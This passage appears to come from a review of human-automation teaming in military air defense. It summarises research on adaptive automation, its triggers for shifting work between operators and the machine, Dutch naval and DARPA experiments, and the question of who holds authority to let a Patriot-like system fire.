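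Transparency can also make people check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), more transparency did not change decision accuracy or workload, but participants verified the automation less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. The researchers count this as a benefit, which it would be if the display had already given people the information they would otherwise have looked up, but it would be dangerous if a clear explanation only made the automation more convincing. Participants in the same experiment checked more and were better at rejecting bad advice when the risk was high, so a weapons designer would want to preserve that extra checking.

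A display can explain the computer's decision only with information the computer used. It could show the crew that the returning fighter has not answered the radio challenge, but not that its transponder is broken, because that report came by voice and was never entered into the computer. The explanation would still help by giving someone a reason to ask why the fighter had not answered. In automatic mode the crew would have to ask, get an answer and stop the launch within the veto period, whereas in semi-automatic mode the missile would not launch while they waited.

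## Automation that adjusts to the operator: adaptive automation and augmented cognition

An air-defense crew may have little to do for hours and then face more missiles than it can handle, so no fixed division of work between crew and machine suits the whole watch. In adaptive automation, the machine changes its own level of automation during operation, based on events or the operator's performance or state, whereas in adaptable automation the operator changes it. Patriot is adaptable in a crude way, because its crew can switch between semi-automatic and automatic mode. An adaptive Patriot would switch itself when its software calculated that the crew could no longer keep up.

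Supporters of adaptive automation want it to hand work back to operators during quiet periods, so that they stay attentive and in practice, and to take work away before they are overwhelmed. In Sinaiko's 1972 study, operators who made the choice themselves did the opposite, leaving more work to the automation when it was quiet and taking over more when they were busy.

### Navy-sponsored origins

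The engineer William Rouse proposed the idea in 1976. When he first described it to pilots in the mid-1970s, their comments ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found them positive but still conservative. Much of the early theory comes from Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report they wrote in 1990 for the U.S. Navy's aircraft development center. They hoped that varying the level of automation in fighter cockpits would avoid the loss of awareness and manual skill that had come with fixed automation, but acknowledged that they had little evidence yet.

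The Navy already used a simple form of adaptive automation in Aegis. Parasuraman and colleagues counted the system's doctrine statements as adaptive because these rules change what the system does when a specified event occurs. If an enemy aircraft comes within a set range, one type of rule prepares a missile and leaves the operator to fire it, while another fires it automatically. Commanders can work out the consequences of a small set of rules before combat. But the rules don't adjust to how busy the crew is, and the researchers warned that they might interact in unforeseen ways.

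### What can trigger a change

An event is only one possible trigger. The table draws on reviews by Parasuraman and colleagues and by de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*.

| Trigger | Example in air defense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A hostile missile reaches a set range and nobody has engaged it | Ignores how busy the operator is |
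| Measured performance | The operator answers the computer's alerts more slowly than usual | Performance has already dropped, and a monitor may do too little to measure |
| Model of the operator | The computer estimates workload from the number and type of tracks | Depends on the quality of the model |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate or pupil size suggests strain | The body reacts late, and a person under strain may still be performing well |
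| Operator's choice | The operator flips a switch | An overloaded operator may not get around to it |

Designers can combine triggers so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another. For example, a computer might adjust its level of automation only when the number of unidentified tracks is high and the operator is slow to respond.

### One control cycle

De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, worked out a performance trigger for Dutch navy ships. Their figures for one warfare officer at a simulated ship's workstation show how a cycle would run:

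1. The computer identifies every track and stores the officer's own identifications separately. When new evidence makes the two disagree, it alerts the officer.
2. It times the officer's response.
3. It compares that time with the officer's average, which was 32.9 seconds over three earlier scenarios.
4. It adds a margin of 3 seconds to absorb small fluctuations, which gives a threshold of 35.9 seconds.
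5. If the officer takes longer than that, the computer treats it as a sign of overload and takes on more of the work. It gives the work back when things become quieter.

A response after 34 seconds would therefore change nothing, while one after 50 seconds would trigger a handover.

The margin is supposed to prevent needless switching, but it did little when the researchers applied the rule to one recorded scenario. Of the officer's 21 responses, seven were slower than the margin allowed, twelve were faster than the average minus 3 seconds, and only two fell in between. A computer that acted on every response could have changed the division of work many times in 25 minutes.

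The researchers made this worse by basing the margin on the standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is and shrinks as data accumulate. With four times as many recorded responses, the margin would fall from 3 seconds to about 1.5, so the computer would react to smaller fluctuations as it collected more data on the officer. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual responses vary, would be a more sensible basis.

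Another safeguard is to wait for a lasting change before switching tasks between person and computer. In experiments for NASA, described in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), people controlled water levels in a fictional plant while watching gauges that the computer could take over. They performed better when the computer switched only after a continued change beyond the threshold than when it switched as soon as they crossed it. They also relied less on the automation but did slightly worse on the gauges.

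A designer could also set separate thresholds for taking work and returning it. The Dutch system might take over when responses exceed 45 seconds and give the work back only when they drop below 25, so it would not switch back and forth for an officer whose responses stay around 35 seconds. A minimum period between changes would also limit switching. Veltman and Jansen (2006), in *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation*, cite experiments in which very frequent switching made performance worse, but note that it is still unclear how often is too often.

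No such setting would make response time a useful trigger within a single Patriot engagement. The officer's threshold of 35.9 seconds is more than twice the 15 seconds a Patriot crew has for a veto, so the computer would detect the overload after the missile had launched. De Greef and Arciszewski suggest adding a forecast, in which the computer would project the course of each track and estimate how many will enter the operator's sector in the next few minutes. In the earlier example, the forecast would give up to four minutes' notice of the returning fighter.

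### Ten minutes of manual control

The best-known evidence for handing work back to the operator comes from *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). In three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while monitoring an automated system that dealt with engine malfunctions. During the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the automation's failures.

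Two groups then did the engine task manually for ten minutes, while a comparison group had no manual period. For one group, the researchers set the time of the switch in advance, using a model of how monitoring declines. For the other, the switch depended on measured performance. When the automation resumed, both manual groups detected significantly more failures than before.

Both triggers worked, so the manual period itself may matter more than how it is timed. If so, an air-defense unit could get much of the benefit by scheduling manual periods at fixed intervals. For example, a Patriot crew might turn off automatic identification for ten minutes every hour and label tracks by hand, without changing the engagement mode. Unlike scheduled manual practice in training, this would aim to improve the crew's attention during the same watch.

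The experiment does not explain why the manual period helped. Doing the engine task may have refreshed participants' knowledge of what a malfunction looked like, or it may only have broken their habit of not looking. The difference matters in air defense because a crew that labeled only friendly airliners during its manual period would not refresh its knowledge of what an attack looks like. The sessions also totaled only 90 minutes, so they can't show whether operators would still benefit after months of such periods.

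Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The Effects of Level of Automation and Adaptive Automation*, varied the level of automation, meaning how much the computer did, and the share of time it was in use. Situation awareness and performance on the main task depended mainly on the level of automation. Low levels gave the best performance and intermediate levels the best awareness, but the better awareness did not come with better performance or less workload.

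Workload and how well people monitored a second task depended mainly on the share of time under automation. The longer the computer ran the main task, the better people did on the second. The level of automation that gave the best performance did not do so when combined with the longest periods of automation. A designer would therefore have to test the level and schedule together, rather than take the best of each from separate studies.

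### Trials with Dutch naval officers

The Dutch work comes closest to air defense. In *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009) aimed to help smaller crews handle more information without leaving them uninformed in quiet periods. Their system works like an extra team member and assesses every track independently, whoever is responsible for it. At the lowest level of automation, operators can look up its assessments as advice. At the next, the system points out where its assessments differ from theirs. Above that, it acts and tells them so that they can intervene, and at the highest level it acts without telling them.

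The computer can change these levels separately for each task and track. During an overload, it could identify the airliners and leave the suspicious tracks to the officer. De Greef and Arciszewski call this global aiding. They distinguish it from local aiding, in which the computer helps with a single case the officer has missed, such as a track still unidentified when it reaches a critical distance.

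To estimate workload, the computer counts the tracks and gives more weight to unknown, suspect and hostile ones, which take more thought. The researchers checked this approach with 18 students, who defended a simulated ship with 9, 19 or 34 tracks in range, of which 1, 7 or 16, respectively, behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload higher each time these numbers increased.

In the main trial, four Dutch warfare officers and four assistants worked through scenarios of about 20 minutes at a realistic workstation. Some scenarios involved conventional naval warfare, and others involved smugglers and a possible terrorist attack. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports an overall efficiency effect of 60%, rising to 65% in the more complicated scenarios, and no negative side effects. The officers did not report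 lower workload or different levels of trust.

This is a large effect in experienced people doing work similar to their real job. But a computer that identifies tracks makes a team more efficient whether or not its members understand the situation, so the figure does not show that the officers would have caught a wrong label. With eight people, the trial could also have missed an occasional side effect.

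A comparison with a non-adaptive mode also can't show whether the officers gained from well-timed help or just from more help. To find out, researchers need a further condition in which the help is always on. De Visser and colleagues included one in a simulated reconnaissance mission with unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles. Their adaptive system recognized targets for participants only when they were missing too many changes on a map. Participants noticed more changes and reported less workload with this system than when target recognition was always on, which suggests that the timing of help can matter.

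The Dutch scenarios without adaptation revealed a problem with using operators' own workload ratings to trigger help. When the situation was harder, officers responded more slowly and left more tracks unidentified, but they did not rate their workload as higher, so a computer that relied on those ratings would have given them no help. De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers kept their effort at a comfortable level by concentrating on the area near the ship and accepting more risk farther out. One officer admitted that his rating should have been the maximum for much of the time, because he had not finished the work.

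Slow responses can also lead a computer to detect overload where there is none. The warfare officers left more alerts waiting than their assistants did, probably because they were sensibly following their training to deal with the dangerous cases and leave routine ones to others.

### Detecting overload from the body

Physiological sensors might detect strain in someone who has not yet made a mistake and has no time to report it. Augmented cognition is a mostly military research program that uses such measures to adjust displays and tasks in real time. DARPA, the U.S. military's advanced research agency, began funding it in the early 2000s.

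DARPA first had to find out which sensors worked. *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment* (St. John, Kobus and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which participants played Warship Commander, a simplified naval air-defense task. They had to identify aircraft that approached a ship in waves and deal with the hostile ones. The researchers varied the difficulty while 11 research groups tested 20 measures, including the brain's electrical activity, its blood oxygen, pupil size, heart rate, skin conductance, posture and pressure on the mouse. Eleven of the measures detected changes in mental activity.

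The result shows that sensors can respond to the demands of a task that resembles air defense, but a computer could have detected a larger wave by counting the aircraft. A sensor is useful only if it adds information that the count doesn't provide, such as a sign that the operator is exhausted. The experiment tested only detection, but DARPA later paid industrial teams to build prototypes that acted on such measurements, for drivers, foot soldiers and the controllers of drones and cruise missiles.

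DARPA's program ended later that decade, but a series of conferences continued under its name. De Greef and Arciszewski presented their performance trigger at one of them in 2007, having deliberately avoided physiological measures. In 2009, Arciszewski and colleagues found no examples of adaptive automation in real operational settings, although Aegis would be one if event-triggered rules count.

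De Greef and Arciszewski's caution came from Veltman and Jansen, who had recorded heart rate, breathing and blinking in Dutch navy operators during simulated missions and had usable data from nine of them. Every four seconds, they scored each of seven measures as 0 for normal, 1 for moderate or 2 for high workload and added the scores for a total between 0 and 14. The total fluctuated from moment to moment and had no clear relation to the number of events in the mission or to the operators' own ratings.

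Talking was part of the problem. Speech changes breathing in a way that makes the interval between heartbeats less regular, which can hide the steadying effect that mental effort normally has. Air-defense operators are likely to talk most when they are busy. The missions varied only moderately in difficulty, so there may have been few real changes to detect. The operators' ratings were also an imperfect standard, because some were missing in 11 of 30 runs, often during an attack.

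Sensors are better at distinguishing very different states. Veltman and Jansen describe a study by Glenn Wilson and colleagues in which a neural network, trained separately for each person, distinguished rest, low workload and high workload in 98.5% of cases. De Greef, Lafeber and colleagues (2009), in *Eye Movement as Indicators of Mental Workload to Trigger Adaptive Automation*, found that as workload rose, people's pupils widened and they looked at each point for longer, but the speed and length of their eye movements did not change. Light also affects pupil size, which makes it harder to use as a measure of workload when the operator is watching a changing display.

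Workload also differs from situation awareness, because an operator can be working hard on the wrong track or sitting calmly with no idea of what is happening. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), Kieran Smith, Tristan Endsley and Torin Clark tried to predict awareness directly. They recorded brain activity, eye movements and other signals from 31 people doing flight-like tasks, and compared these signals with the participants' answers to freeze questions. Their models predicted about a third of the variation in total scores. The models predicted projection best and barely predicted comprehension, the level that automation affected in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

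Veltman and Jansen's more basic objection would apply even to a perfect sensor. People already adapt to difficult work, by trying harder or lowering their standards, and a computer that adapts at the same time can work against them. Suppose an operator facing 30 tracks decides to ignore the distant ones and relaxes. The computer detects low strain, treats this as spare capacity and hands over more tracks. The operator ignores those too, and the computer again detects no strain.

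### Suggesting a change or imposing it

In 2025, researchers at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested how changes in automation should happen. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four simple tasks at once: respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and manage fuel. The computer could take over any of the tasks and did them about as well as a novice.

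The researchers avoided noisy sensors by calculating workload from a model of the tasks. When workload rose above an upper limit, the computer chose the task whose automation would help most. When workload fell below a lower limit, the computer chose a task to give back to the aviator. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed color to suggest the handoff, and the aviator decided. With forced handoffs, the computer made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.

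In half the trials, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits. Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations and answered SAGAT questions when the simulation was frozen. The table shows the average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Level of awareness | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
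| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Aviators who made the changes themselves understood the situation better. They also scored much higher on the radio task, averaging 62 and 77, compared with 48 and 41 with forced handoffs. The gain in comprehension may come partly from the questions, since one was about which tasks had been automated, and people easily remember changes they made themselves. Their perception scores were lower, perhaps because deciding on each suggestion drew attention from the displays.

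Vogl and colleagues also concluded that the panel raised workload and reduced comprehension and projection, and they recommended hiding it by default. Their averages support only the conclusion about comprehension, which was lower with the panel. Projection was much higher with the panel, as was aviators' efficiency at handling several tasks at once, and workload ratings were about the same in all four conditions. The study is therefore better evidence for letting operators decide than for hiding the computer's reasoning from them.

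However, voluntary handoffs take time, and a suggestion that appears during a 15-second veto period gives the crew another decision when time is shortest. The computer in this study also had the scenario in advance, so it could predict workload five seconds ahead more reliably than it could in a real attack.

### Changes at the wrong moment

Adaptive automation gives operators something new to track, because the division of work can change without their doing anything. In Montgomery's first experiment, people made more mode errors when the computer switched tasks by itself, especially when it switched them in both directions. They kept responding to gauges that the computer had already taken over. In the second experiment, they made fewer such errors when the computer told them to switch and they did it themselves.

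An unneeded response to a gauge does no harm, but in 2003 a Patriot tactical director ordered launchers to ready without realizing that the system would fire. People had chosen the system's mode. If the software had changed the mode a minute before the order, even a director who remembered every order given that night could have been wrong about what the system would do next.

Switching a task between manual and automatic control also takes effort. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, tested 120 people in three experiments and found that workload stayed higher for a time after a switch. A system that took over a task to relieve an operator would therefore increase the operator's workload at first.

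In the worst case, the computer shifts work to the crew and then back within minutes. On a quiet night, for example, it detects that the crew has too little to do and gives it 20 tracks to label by hand. A raid begins two minutes later, and the computer takes the tracks back. The crew has to adjust twice just when it most needs a steady picture, and it may not know which labels it made. Forecasts can reduce this risk, but only for attackers that the radar has already detected. A fixed schedule cannot account for when a raid will begin, but with one the crew at least knows when the next change is due.

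### Who may let the machine fire

Most of these experiments shifted tasks such as watching gauges or identifying tracks between the operator and the machine. Shifting the decision to launch is more serious because it changes who has authority to use force. If a Patriot system switched itself from semi-automatic to automatic mode when its crew was overloaded, the crew would go from management by consent to management by exception just when it was least able to veto a launch.

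Parasuraman and colleagues thought the operator should approve any change in the level of automation, except where failing to act would have immediate and dire consequences. Such exceptions might be rare in a fighter cockpit, but they would cover much of the job in missile defense.

Arciszewski and colleagues handle authority through working agreements, in which users decide in advance the least and the most that the computer may do. A crew could allow it to identify any track during an overload, but never to fire on a possible aircraft without approval. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe diagrams that record who has each task and who controls it, which they consider essential for keeping responsibilities clear as conditions change. Such agreements make the computer's limits explicit. On a Patriot battery, the higher command that sets the weapons control status decides much of what those limits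 are, so neither the crew nor the software could properly extend them during a fight.

The safety net for missed threats is the hardest case. De Greef and Arciszewski would trigger it when a hostile missile reaches a set range and the crew has not engaged it. They recognize that the operator may have missed the threat or may be postponing a decision with serious consequences, but the computer detects the same inaction in both cases. If the software had wrongly labeled the returning fighter as a missile, it could not have distinguished a crew holding fire while waiting for a radio reply from a crew that had not noticed the track.

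A "hold" button would let the crew tell the computer that the delay was deliberate. The crew would have to remember to press it, and commanders would have to decide how long a hold could delay a launch if the track really was a missile.
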